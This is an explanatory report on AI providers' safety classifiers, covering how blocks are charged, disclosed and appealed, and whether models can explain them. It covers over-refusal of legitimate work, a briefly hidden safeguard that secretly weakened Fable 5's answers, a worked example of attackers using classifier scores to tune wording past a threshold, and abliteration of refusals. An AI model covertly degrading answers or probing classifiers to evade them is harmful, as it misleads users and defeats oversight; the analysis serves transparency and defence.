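The toxicologist's institute pays about 60 percent more than it would for an answer from Fable 5.2, and its answer comes from a weaker model. A security researcher whose request is the same length pays less than usual. The blocked biology request costs 50 times as much as one of the attacker's short probes because the charge depends on length, not on how suspicious the request looks.

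The published rules make no exception for a mistaken block and allow many charges that customers would consider unfair. Anthropic's developer pages refer to low "volumes" of false positives, while its help page refers to the lowest "rates". Volumes can be low because few customers work in toxicology, even if the classifier often blocks those who do. Anthropic also may not count blocks within its safety margin as false positives.

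Anthropic resumed charging about seven weeks after it retrained Fable 5's first biology classifier, so the people whom the original version had blocked over school biology were spared the charge.

A fallback credit refunds one extra cost of switching models. When a conversation is long, Anthropic can store the processed text in a cache, so that the model can reread it for a tenth of the normal input price or less. Each model has its own cache, and writing the text into a new one costs at least 1.25 times the normal price. Without the credit, switching to Opus 5 with 100,000 stored tokens would cost about $0.63 instead of $0.05.

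The server-side fallback and Anthropic's add-on apply this credit automatically. To get it, developers who write their own retry have to resend the request within five minutes, essentially unchanged except for an added code from the refusal. These conditions suit a program better than a person who stops to think about the block. The credit doesn't apply to batches or Haiku 5.5.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft do

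OpenAI relies more on delay, as with GPT-5.6's paused answers. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar checks in ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API. If the product withholds the answer, OpenAI suggests a narrower request with less procedural detail. In one version for API customers, the check runs before streaming starts, so a failed check leaves no partial text.

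OpenAI has also used weaker models as substitutes. In early 2026, Codex sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Affected users could regain the stronger model by joining a programme for verified users. The checks applied mostly to accounts, but OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests in most cases. ChatGPT already worked message by message when routing emotional conversations, a feature OpenAI began testing in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called those switches temporary in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

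OpenAI's API customers can lose access to GPT-5 if their requests are flagged repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company first sends a warning email, then cuts off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. To keep one user's requests from cutting off everyone else, a customer can assign a code to each of its users. OpenAI may then block only the user responsible, but it says it can't currently unblock an individual code. Anthropic introduced a similar way to single out end users in October 2026.

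OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an explicit error that an ordinary error monitor would catch. If the customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data, the error may arrive partway through a streamed response.

If Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on Azure blocks a prompt, the developer gets an error. If it stops the answer, the response counts as successful but is labeled as filtered. Microsoft charges for evaluating the prompt in both cases. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, a developer describes a service that answers questions about vaccines. "Are vaccines safe?" worked, but when users asked whether it was true that vaccines cause autism, the filter returned an error before the model could correct the claim.

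## What are users told about a block, and how can they contest it?

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks an API request, the developer usually receives a category and a one-sentence explanation. The response contains no score and doesn't identify the passage that caused the block. People who think a block was wrong can send feedback or contact support, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a formal way to appeal a single blocked answer.

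### What Anthropic's API discloses

Suppose the institute's program sends the toxicologist's question about nerve signals through the API, and it triggers a block. The program receives the category "bio" and an explanation. In Anthropic's cybersecurity example for developers, the explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", which adds almost nothing to the category. Anthropic warns that the wording can change, so developers should show it to people and not write software that depends on it. If a block fits none of the named categories, the category and the explanation are both empty.

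The API does not return the score, the threshold, the passage that triggered the block or the classifier's version. The score and threshold would let the toxicologist tell a request just over the threshold, which a small rewording might fix, from one far above it. The version would show whether a block that appeared overnight followed an update. The passage would probably help most, because the classifier also reads files, search results and earlier messages, any of which may have raised the score.

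A developer who isn't told which passage caused a block has to search for it. If a request contains 64 documents and one of them causes the block, the developer can find it in six more requests by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. The search fails if several documents each raise the score a little, or if the classifier's decision varies when the same request is repeated. Anthropic also charges for blocked biology requests, and a series of slightly different blocked requests looks much like an attack on the classifier.

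Developers received even less information in 2025. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API returned the stop reason "refusal" and any text already written, but no message about the cause. Developers had to write their own notice for users. They could often guess the subject of the blocked request because the classifiers covered little besides weapons at the time. Guessing is much less reliable now because the same stop reason covers subjects ranging from malware to requests for the model's reasoning.

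Claude's own apps show a notice when they switch models. Anthropic's help page lists the subjects that can cause a switch, but doesn't mention whether the notice identifies the subject that caused it. In another company's app, users see only what that company passes on.

### What other companies disclose

OpenAI's API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy" when its cybersecurity checks intervene. The code can mean that OpenAI has temporarily cut off a customer's access. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it can also mean that a single request looked suspicious, so these customers can't tell from the code alone which of the two happened.

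OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that a notice about an additional check doesn't in itself mean they have broken its rules. Some notices don't specify which subject triggered them. In the forum discussion *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a user reported asking ChatGPT to fetch an ordinary configuration file through a connected tool. The reply was "This tool call was blocked by OpenAI's safety checks", with advice to check what the user was sending. Another user spent two days testing different setups and found that tools without parameters still worked. A check that reads the parameters would produce this pattern, but users couldn't confirm the cause from the notice.

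Google tells users more about a block in some products than in others. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API returns an error with a short code, such as "safety" or "jailbreak", and a generic message. AI Studio, Google's testing site, also shows the category of harm and how likely the filter judged it to be.

Google tells Gemini customers on Google Cloud much more about a block, according to its *Safety and content filters*. The adjustable filters give an answer two scores in each of four categories, one for the probability of harm and one for its severity, and mark the category that caused the block. In Google's sample, an answer blocked as dangerous content has a probability score of 0.954 and a severity score of 0.434. Customers choose the threshold, so they can see how far above it the answer was. Google also doesn't update these filters for a model version it has already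 released, so a filter update can't be the reason a verdict changes within that version.

Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes four severity levels, from safe to high, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Azure reports the levels separately for the prompt and the answer. Customers can also receive these labels from filters set not to block, which lets them find likely false positives before they turn blocking on.

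| Service | How a block appears | Reason given | Score or level given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Successful response marked "refusal" | One of five categories and a sentence, or neither | None |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity checks | Error | The code "cyber_policy" | None |
| Gemini API | Error | A short code | None in the error |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, adjustable filters | Answer removed and marked "safety" | The category that caused the block | Probability and severity scores |
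| OpenAI models on Azure | Error for a prompt, "filtered" label for an answer | The category, for the prompt or the answer | One of four severity levels |

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Google and Microsoft. Their detailed reports mostly concern hate, harassment, sexual content and violence, where revealing a score does little damage. Google's closest category to Anthropic's is "dangerous content", which covers harmful goods and activities in general. Google's fixed filters, which customers can't adjust, return only a code, which for some blocked prompts is "other". Its adjustable filters are off by default for recent Gemini models and return no scores when off.

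Even a category label with no explanation can help users recognise a mistaken block. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* describes a developer who instructed a French chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal form of address. Azure blocked this and labelled it "Sexual (medium)". The developer could tell immediately from the label that the filter was wrong, but not which words had triggered it.

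Not every Azure product provides detailed labels. In *o3 deep research*, another developer describes a research agent that occasionally stopped with the reason "content_filter". The developer could not find out whether the prompt, the answer or material from a search had triggered the filter.

### The safeguard that Fable 5's users could not see

With one exception, all these systems at least report that something was blocked. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, its safeguard on frontier model development weakened answers without telling the user.

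Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Goldman reported that the paragraph described "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that users would not see. Anthropic removed the description when it revised the card on June 11, but the changelog records this. A section on model welfare still covers the first version, which Anthropic says "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Fable 5 therefore kept answering while the software reduced its abilities.

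Anthropic has published little about how this worked. According to the card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase the company's measures of distress. Outside users could not have learned from this what a weakened answer would look like.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with fewer safeguards. It said the classifiers target work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chips. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical barrier would also stop people who ignore the terms.

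The protest began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

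Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation from the company's account for developers. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to release Fable 5 quickly with few false positives, and it called this "the wrong tradeoff". It added, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The hidden version ran for at most three days, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12.

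The company apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction, which is still one of the API's five categories. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category entirely, and Howard's objection applies equally to a visible block. Lambert was more concerned about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and consistent in doing so.

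### How much secrecy hinders an attacker

Anthropic bases its case for secrecy on the claim that attackers learn from what a classifier reveals. This is certainly true of scores. Suppose an attacker's request scores 0.95, the threshold is 0.80, and the attacker has thought of ten changes in wording. Five would lower the score by 0.04 each and the other five would raise it by 0.04 each, but the attacker doesn't know which are which.

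If the API returned scores, the attacker could send the original request, test each of the ten changes alone, and then combine the five that helped. This twelfth request would score 0.75 and pass. If the API returned only a verdict, each change tested alone would produce the same block, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones helped. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations would pass, so trying them at random would take around 90 requests on average.

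The argument for withholding details is much weaker for categories. An attacker who asks for help with malware already knows the subject is cybersecurity, while a user with an innocent question often doesn't know what triggered the classifier, so naming the category helps that user more than the attacker. Naming the passage that triggered the block would show the innocent user what to remove, but it would also show the attacker what to disguise.

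The people Anthropic most wanted to stop could detect the safeguard by testing for it, although hiding all of it should in theory have given them nothing to learn from. They were developers of large models, who routinely measure the quality of their code, and Anthropic had already disclosed in the system card that the safeguard existed. They could run the same task with another model or from another account and compare the results. Secrecy would still have made each test slower and less certain, but it would have fooled a student far more easily than a rival company, because the student had no second model for comparison.

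Anthropic also argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, but the benefit was probably small. If the visible version affected 0.05 percent of traffic instead of the 0.03 percent expected for the hidden one, the difference was about two requests in every 10,000.

Outsiders could not check the claim that the hidden version had very few false positives. People can't report a mistake if they don't know a safeguard has affected them, so a lack of complaints would not have been evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's announcement of a visible replacement so soon afterward also weakened the argument about speed, although the company warned that the replacement might make more mistakes.

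### What hidden weakening costs users

A visible block at least lets the user reword the question or try another model. A user who isn't told that an answer was weakened may spend a day debugging it, or abandon a good idea because the model's version of it didn't work.

Critics also argued that users could no longer trust Fable 5's answers. How far this is true depends on the user. Let w be the share of requests that a safeguard weakens, and q the share of other answers that are poor for ordinary reasons. If every weakened answer is poor, the safeguard accounts for this share of all poor answers:

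w / (w + (1 − w) × q)

If q is 5 percent and w is 0.03 percent, Anthropic's estimate, the safeguard would account for about 0.6 percent of poor answers, so an average user would almost always be wrong to blame it for one. For a team that builds training infrastructure, w might be 30 percent, and the safeguard would then account for about 90 percent of the team's poor answers. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which group they were in, so researchers close to the restricted subjects had good reason to doubt everything the model told them.

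Secrecy would have done the most damage in research. Understanding AI reports a worry that it would hinder academic work. It would also have made tests of the model itself misleading. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, scored 88.0 percent. The system card also reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, which probably explains the gap. Outside testers can count visible fallbacks too, but with a hidden safeguard they would have seen only a lower score and might have concluded that the model was worse than it was.

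Another complaint is that users could not know which model had answered. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the original plan as a hidden switch to a less capable model, but according to the system card, Fable 5 wrote the answer itself with reduced abilities. In that case, the label "Fable 5" would have been literally correct, but users would still have been misled about the quality of the answer they were paying for.

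The Center for AI Safety also reports a suspicion that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic's documents give this some support. The API guide describes the category as help with "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict, and the system card calls the first version a set of "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic may have had both commercial and safety reasons, and no public evidence shows which mattered more. But hiding the safeguard makes the suspicion harder to confirm or rule out, because outsiders can't check whether it affects only the subjects the company has named.

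A company therefore has a reasonable case for keeping scores secret, but a poor one for hiding that it has interfered with an answer.

### What the public can learn about errors

Published error rates are incomplete. Anthropic has released several figures for Fable 5, but not the false positive rate for each category, which the toxicologist would want. OpenAI reported the precision of its biology monitor for GPT-5 but not for the expanded system in GPT-5.6. Google's and Microsoft's guides explain how their filters grade content but not how often the filters are wrong.

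All these figures exclude traffic that bypasses the classifier. Such bypassing happened on a large scale at Anthropic, which disclosed in a Risk Report published on August 14, 2026, that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where paid contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the details.

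The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and most could hold open conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but according to the report, many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unskilled people with dangerous intentions.

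A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic therefore had no list of suspicious exchanges, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the full transcripts of everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

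Anthropic says it has fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. The review is reassuring about obvious requests but less so about disguised ones, because a language model that reads transcripts can be fooled in some of the same ways as a classifier.

Outsiders had almost no chance of noticing that the classifiers were off, because a missing block looks the same as an ordinary answer, whereas a wrongful block may prompt a complaint. The contractors had no reason to expect blocks on harmless requests, and anyone with harmful intentions had an incentive to keep quiet. Anthropic's previous Risk Report appeared in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off.

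The public knows about the gap because Anthropic chose to describe it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's safety policy commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing problems it could have kept private. He agrees with Anthropic that the main concern is the likelihood of similar gaps elsewhere. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would now think it quite possible that the request had never gone through them.

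### Feedback, appeals and verification

Claude's apps have a "Send feedback" option for reporting a wrongful block. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to reply or reconsider the request. If a request is blocked as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning and rewording doesn't help, Anthropic tells developers to contact support with the request ID.

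OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button for individual answers, but warned in an earlier version of its help page that this feedback "does not immediately remove account-level checks". Users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can write to support with the exact notice, the model, the time and a short description of the task. These details might let staff find the request in OpenAI's records, but the page doesn't set a deadline for a reply or describe how staff would review the case.

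Restrictions on a whole account are easier to contest. OpenAI tells API customers to contact support if it has wrongly limited their access and they can't wait for the seven-day restriction to end. Anthropic lets banned users appeal and publishes the results.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
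| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

The first row comes from the January edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) and the second from the July edition (Anthropic, 2026). The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Neither row measures wrongful blocks, because both cover bans, which close accounts for breaking the company's rules. A block may stop only one answer to a customer in good standing, and Anthropic publishes no comparable count of complaints about blocks.

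For professionals, the most useful remedy is often a programme that relaxes the safeguards for verified users. Anthropic runs two. People with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development. The toxicologist's institute could apply to the second, but an independent researcher or a patient reading about a rare disease could not apply as an individual.

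Approval may not cover the model someone wants to use. The cybersecurity programme doesn't currently include Opus 5.5. Organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through the programme can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, so a security team may have to choose between Opus 5.5 and fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme has similar limits. Approval for its first cybersecurity level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service, workspace, model and product. A second level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. For biology access, OpenAI considers researchers at approved organisations. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist with a paid individual subscription complains that the restrictions affect half of their work and asks why individuals can't apply. The biologist accepts the need for safeguards and points out that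 background checks and identity documents already exist.

These programmes change how a user's future requests are handled, but they don't review whether an earlier block was a mistake. An application that takes weeks also doesn't help someone who needs an answer today. Customers of Google and Microsoft can often fix a false positive immediately by adjusting the filter themselves. It wouldn't be sensible for either company to allow this for its most serious categories, and people using a customer's chatbot usually can't change the settings.

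### Whether the law gives a right to reasons

No known law in force clearly entitles a user to be told why a single chatbot answer was blocked. European Union law comes closest, but part of the question is still unsettled there.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to give reasons when they restrict that information because it is illegal or breaks their terms. They must also give reasons when they suspend an account or all or part of the service. They have to state the facts they relied on, the rule they applied, whether they used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. Larger platforms that distribute users' content to the public must also handle complaints, and qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints.

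These rules fit blocked answers poorly. The answer comes from the model rather than the user, and an input classifier may have blocked the prompt before the model wrote anything. The user could argue that they did provide the prompt, and that refusing to process it partially suspends the service. No known ruling has decided between these readings or settled how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

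Anthropic takes a narrow view of its legal duties. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the Act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, without listing them. It includes "prompt classifiers" among the built-in protections that also apply to the parts outside the Act. This is Anthropic's own interpretation, and a regulator or court could disagree. The case for a statement of reasons would be much clearer if Anthropic removed something a user had shared publicly through Claude than if a classifier blocked an answer.

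The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers a different route. Article 22 covers decisions that a company makes about a person by purely automated means. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can often demand human review, and Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must let people understand how their data were used, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

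These rights apply only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The usual examples are a refused loan and an automated rejection for a job. One blocked answer, often followed by an answer from a weaker model, would rarely qualify. A ban that took away someone's livelihood would be more likely to qualify, especially if the company had based it on information about the person. The use of such information could matter for Claude, because Anthropic says it also considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards.

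The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and the list does not include chatbot safety classifiers.

Users in the EU could try a simpler request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not an automated decision had serious effects. A stored classifier score linked to a named account could well count as personal data. Anthropic or OpenAI might refuse to release it, citing trade secrecy or security, and no known court case has tested whether they could.

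## Can a refusal be traced to the model or the classifier, and can the model explain it?

A developer using the API can usually tell a classifier block from a model refusal, because only a block carries the stop reason "refusal". The signs are weaker in apps. Asking the model doesn't settle which one occurred, because the model has no access to the classifier's reasons and can only infer them from the conversation.

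### Telling a block from a model refusal

Anthropic attributes this marker to safety classifiers in both its current streaming guide and *Stop reasons and fallback*, which covers Fable 5.2. Bricken and colleagues wrote in their June 2026 guide that both kinds of refusal carry the marker, which no longer holds. Anthropic had already divided refusals into three types in an edition of the streaming guide from the time of Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, so the June statement was more likely a mistake than an older rule.

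In late 2026, "refusal" means that a classifier acted, even when the category is empty. A program that interprets an empty category as the model declining will wrongly attribute the classifier's block to the model.

Anthropic's wording can lead to this mistake. Its table of stop reasons defines "refusal" as "Claude declined to respond", and its sample code prints "Claude was unable to process this request". Its guide for agent developers calls this stop reason the simplest way to detect when "the model declines a request". Developers who copy the sample code will show users a message that attributes the block to Claude. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents on models from several companies, instead defines the same stop reason as a streaming classifier intervening.

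The API's usage record can also help trace a refusal. If a classifier blocks a request before the answer starts, the record shows zero output tokens for the blocked model, so that model can't have written a refusal.

| What someone notices | Likeliest source | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The stop reason "refusal" | A safety classifier | Nothing else, under the current rules |
| Sentences that decline, in an ordinary answer | The model | The app's instructions, or a warning that a classifier triggered |
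| A notice and a new model label in Claude's apps | A safety classifier | A new label alone may mean that the user changed models |
| An answer that breaks off | A safety classifier or a length limit | The stop reason shows which |
| An empty answer marked as finished | The model, which ended its turn at once | A block, in Managed Agents |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Claude's apps start each conversation with a system prompt, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces one from November 9. The prompt tells Opus 5 that Anthropic may send it reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires", and lists a cybersecurity warning and an ethics reminder among them. If Opus 5 then declines in its own words, the refusal looks like the model's own, even though a classifier prompted it. Anthropic doesn't publish how often this happens.

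The prompt also forbids work on malicious code, even for education. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API. Opus 5 could therefore decline a request in the app but help with it through the API, with no classifier involved either time.

Both kinds of refusal can also occur in one exchange. A classifier may block a question to Fable 5.2, and Opus 5 may then receive the question and write its own refusal.

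### Asking the model why it refused

Suppose the toxicologist's question about nerve signals triggers a block on Fable 5.2, and Opus 5 answers it instead. The toxicologist then asks, "Why did you refuse?" The question has a false premise, because neither model refused. If Opus 5 accepts the premise, it has to give a reason for a decision it never made.

One reason to distrust the model's explanation of a refusal is that a separate system made the decision, and the model receives no information about why. The model can only guess at the cause from the text of the conversation, as an outsider would.

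When a text classifier blocks an answer, it is accurate to say that a separate system made the decision. The text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with its own weights and computation. The claim is less clear-cut for the activation probe, because the probe uses the protected model's internal states.

The model receives no reasons for a specific refusal, but it does receive general information. Opus 5's system prompt includes a notice that the user "may have selected" a Fable model and that a safeguard may have redirected the query. It doesn't indicate whether this happened in the current conversation or which classifier acted.

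The prompt also gives Opus 5 a passage to quote from Fable 5's launch announcement. The passage mentions cybersecurity but not biology, and it includes the June figure of under 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic changed the substitute model named in the passage from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5 could follow these instructions exactly and still give the toxicologist a cybersecurity explanation for a biology block, along with an error rate measured on an older model.

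The API provides more specific information when a request switches models. The response includes a marker with the category of the block, and developers must send this marker back with the conversation. Anthropic says the API uses the marker's position to check the reasoning stored around it, but doesn't say whether the next model can read the marker. If it can, Opus 5 could report that the category was biology. A developer could also paste the category and its one-sentence explanation into the conversation. The model could then repeat them correctly, but it would still have no information about which passage raised the score.

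Outsiders can't rule out that Claude's apps give the model more information. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison quotes a conversation in which Claude described further instructions that depend on the features in use, and he concludes that crucial parts remain unpublished. A model can often report text in its context, so if Anthropic included the classifier's reasons there, the model could report them.

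Without them, the model's explanation is a guess, though sometimes a good one. Anyone who read the toxicologist's question would suspect the biology classifier. The guess is least reliable when the toxicologist most needs help, such as when a passage in an uploaded file caused the refusal or the score was barely above the threshold.

Opus 5 also has little basis for explaining what Fable 5.2 was doing before the block. The API removes Fable 5 and 5.1's private reasoning before an Opus model reads the conversation, and presumably does the same for Fable 5.2. Switching back to Fable 5.2 wouldn't help much either. It never decided to refuse, so it has no decision to remember, and the old question may trigger the classifier again.

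### The activation probe as a hard case

An activation probe computes its score from the protected model's own activations, so its verdict depends partly on that model. It might seem that the model represented the request as dangerous and the probe only detected this.

But the standard for what counts as harmful comes from outside the model. Cunningham and colleagues trained their experimental probe to reproduce the scores of another classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. A high score means that the model's activations resemble those from exchanges labeled harmful. The probe makes this comparison separately from the model's answer, and the model may have been writing a helpful reply at the time.

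The final verdict can also change while the model's internal state stays the same. In the earlier example, the probe's logit stayed at 1.0, and the text classifier's logit decided whether the exchange passed. If Anthropic retrains only the text classifier, the system could start to block an exchange that used to pass, even though the protected model's activations are the same. The model can't find the reason for this change in itself.

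The activations may still contain something like a recognition of danger that the model also uses when it refuses on its own. Researchers can suppress a model's refusals by editing its internals, a technique called abliteration, so some internal features do drive refusals. The probe might read the same features.

Cunningham and colleagues don't test this. Researchers could shift the activations in the direction that raises the probe's score and check whether the model starts to refuse. If it did, the probe's score would be some evidence about the model's own judgement, but the block would still depend on the weights, the averaging and the threshold that the company chose. The probe also flags harmless science more often than the text classifier does, which suggests that it responds partly to the subject, not only to danger.

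To report the probe's decision, the model would need access to the probe's weights and threshold, as well as the text classifier's score. Even a model that could accurately describe its own internal states would lack this information.

### Guard models that write out their reasons

If a guard model reasons in writing, as OpenAI's monitor does, the company could show that reasoning to the user or pass it to the model that has to explain the block. This would help only if the written reasons were the ones that produced the verdict.

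In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na concludes that a guard model's written reasoning may justify a decision the model has already reached. Na fitted a probe to the model's internal state late in the reasoning, just before the verdict, then applied it to states from the beginning and middle. The probe already classed the early state as harmful, and its confidence barely changed from there to the verdict. When the model wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5 percent of inputs.

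The rewriting test is weak evidence by itself, because sound reasoning should also reach the same verdict each time. The flat confidence is stronger evidence, although the probe may have detected the subject of the text rather than a settled decision. A more direct test would change a step in the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

A guard can also give a plausible explanation when it wrote no reasoning before its decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which decides first and produces a reasoning text only on request. The researchers compared these texts with the reasoning of the larger system that had trained LR-Guard, and found a similarity in meaning of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 would be identical. This shows that LR-Guard can imitate the larger system's explanations,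 but not that it made its own decision for the same reasons.

Asking a guard to point to the offending passage is a more modest demand. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and answers that four models produced in response. Three large language models labelled each text and quoted evidence for their label, and people handled the cases without a usable quotation.

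YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the guard best at citing evidence, had F1 scores of 84 to 88 percent on its verdicts. It scored only 12 to 15 percent when Wu and colleagues compared the passages it cited with the reference quotations. A guard can evidently reach the right verdict without identifying the passage that justifies it.

The low scores may overstate the problem, because such measures penalise short quotations. If the reference passage has 50 words and a guard quotes four of them, every quoted word is correct but the guard has found only 8 percent of the passage. Its F1 score would be:

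2 × 1 × 0.08 / (1 + 0.08) ≈ 15 percent

Those four words might be enough for a user who wants to know what to rephrase.

Studies of general-purpose models suggest the same thing. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used artificial, clearly misaligned reasoning as a stress test and reported that models can act on it while giving an explanation that looks acceptable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites growing evidence that written reasoning often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer. Neither paper tested safety classifiers, but both give reason to check a guard's explanation before relying on it.

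### How well models know their own refusals

Explaining a classifier's decision should be harder for a model than explaining its own, so how well models predict their own refusals gives some idea of how well they could explain a classifier's. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings.

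| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct when the model usually answered but sometimes refused | Correct when it usually refused but sometimes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The high overall figures come mostly from easy cases. If a model refuses one of three wordings of a request, always predicting "answer" is right two times in three. On such requests, the Claude models did only somewhat better than this baseline, GPT-5.2 roughly matched it, and Llama did worse. The models were also often confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to four fifths of its wrong predictions.

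Gondil measured separately how well each model distinguished the requests it would refuse from those it would answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at distinguishing requests it will refuse from requests it will answer.

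Llama distinguished the requests better than GPT-5.2 did (a d′ of 3.29 versus 2.40), but it made fewer correct predictions because it misjudged its own threshold for refusing and predicted refusals too readily. A model that tries to guess a classifier's verdict has the same difficulty. Even if it ranked every request perfectly by danger, it wouldn't know where the company had set the threshold.

The study measures prediction, which is easier than explanation. A model can correctly predict that it will refuse a request for a bomb recipe by judging the request, without any special knowledge of itself. Gondil also doesn't describe a step for separating classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. Sonnet 4.5 had weapons filters on the API, so some of its recorded refusals could have been blocks. Such blocks can't be the main reason predictions about weapons were among the least accurate,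 because other companies' models also predicted poorly on weapons requests.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to describe which instructions would make it refuse, such as one saying that it was a homework assistant for children. The paper reports that instructions very rarely turned an answer into a refusal, so the model had too few examples to learn to predict that outcome.

No known study has compared a model's explanation of a classifier's block with the actual cause. Researchers could do this with an open guard model by removing passages from a blocked conversation until the block disappeared, then asking the protected model which passage was responsible. They should also ask a second model that had only read the conversation. If the protected model did no better than this reader, its explanations would contain no inside knowledge.

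### Reading a block as the model's character

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safety classifiers. Mythos 5 could therefore have answered the question about protein that Fable 5 rerouted, with no difference in the model's values. The rerouting doesn't show that the model was timid or thought its users were dangerous, although users naturally treat a block as something Claude decided.

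Anthropic's tests, reported in the system card for both models, also found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts about the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. These tests don't cover the same topics as the biology classifier, so they can't show how Fable 5 would have responded to every blocked question. But they make it unlikely that a generally overcautious model caused the launch complaints.

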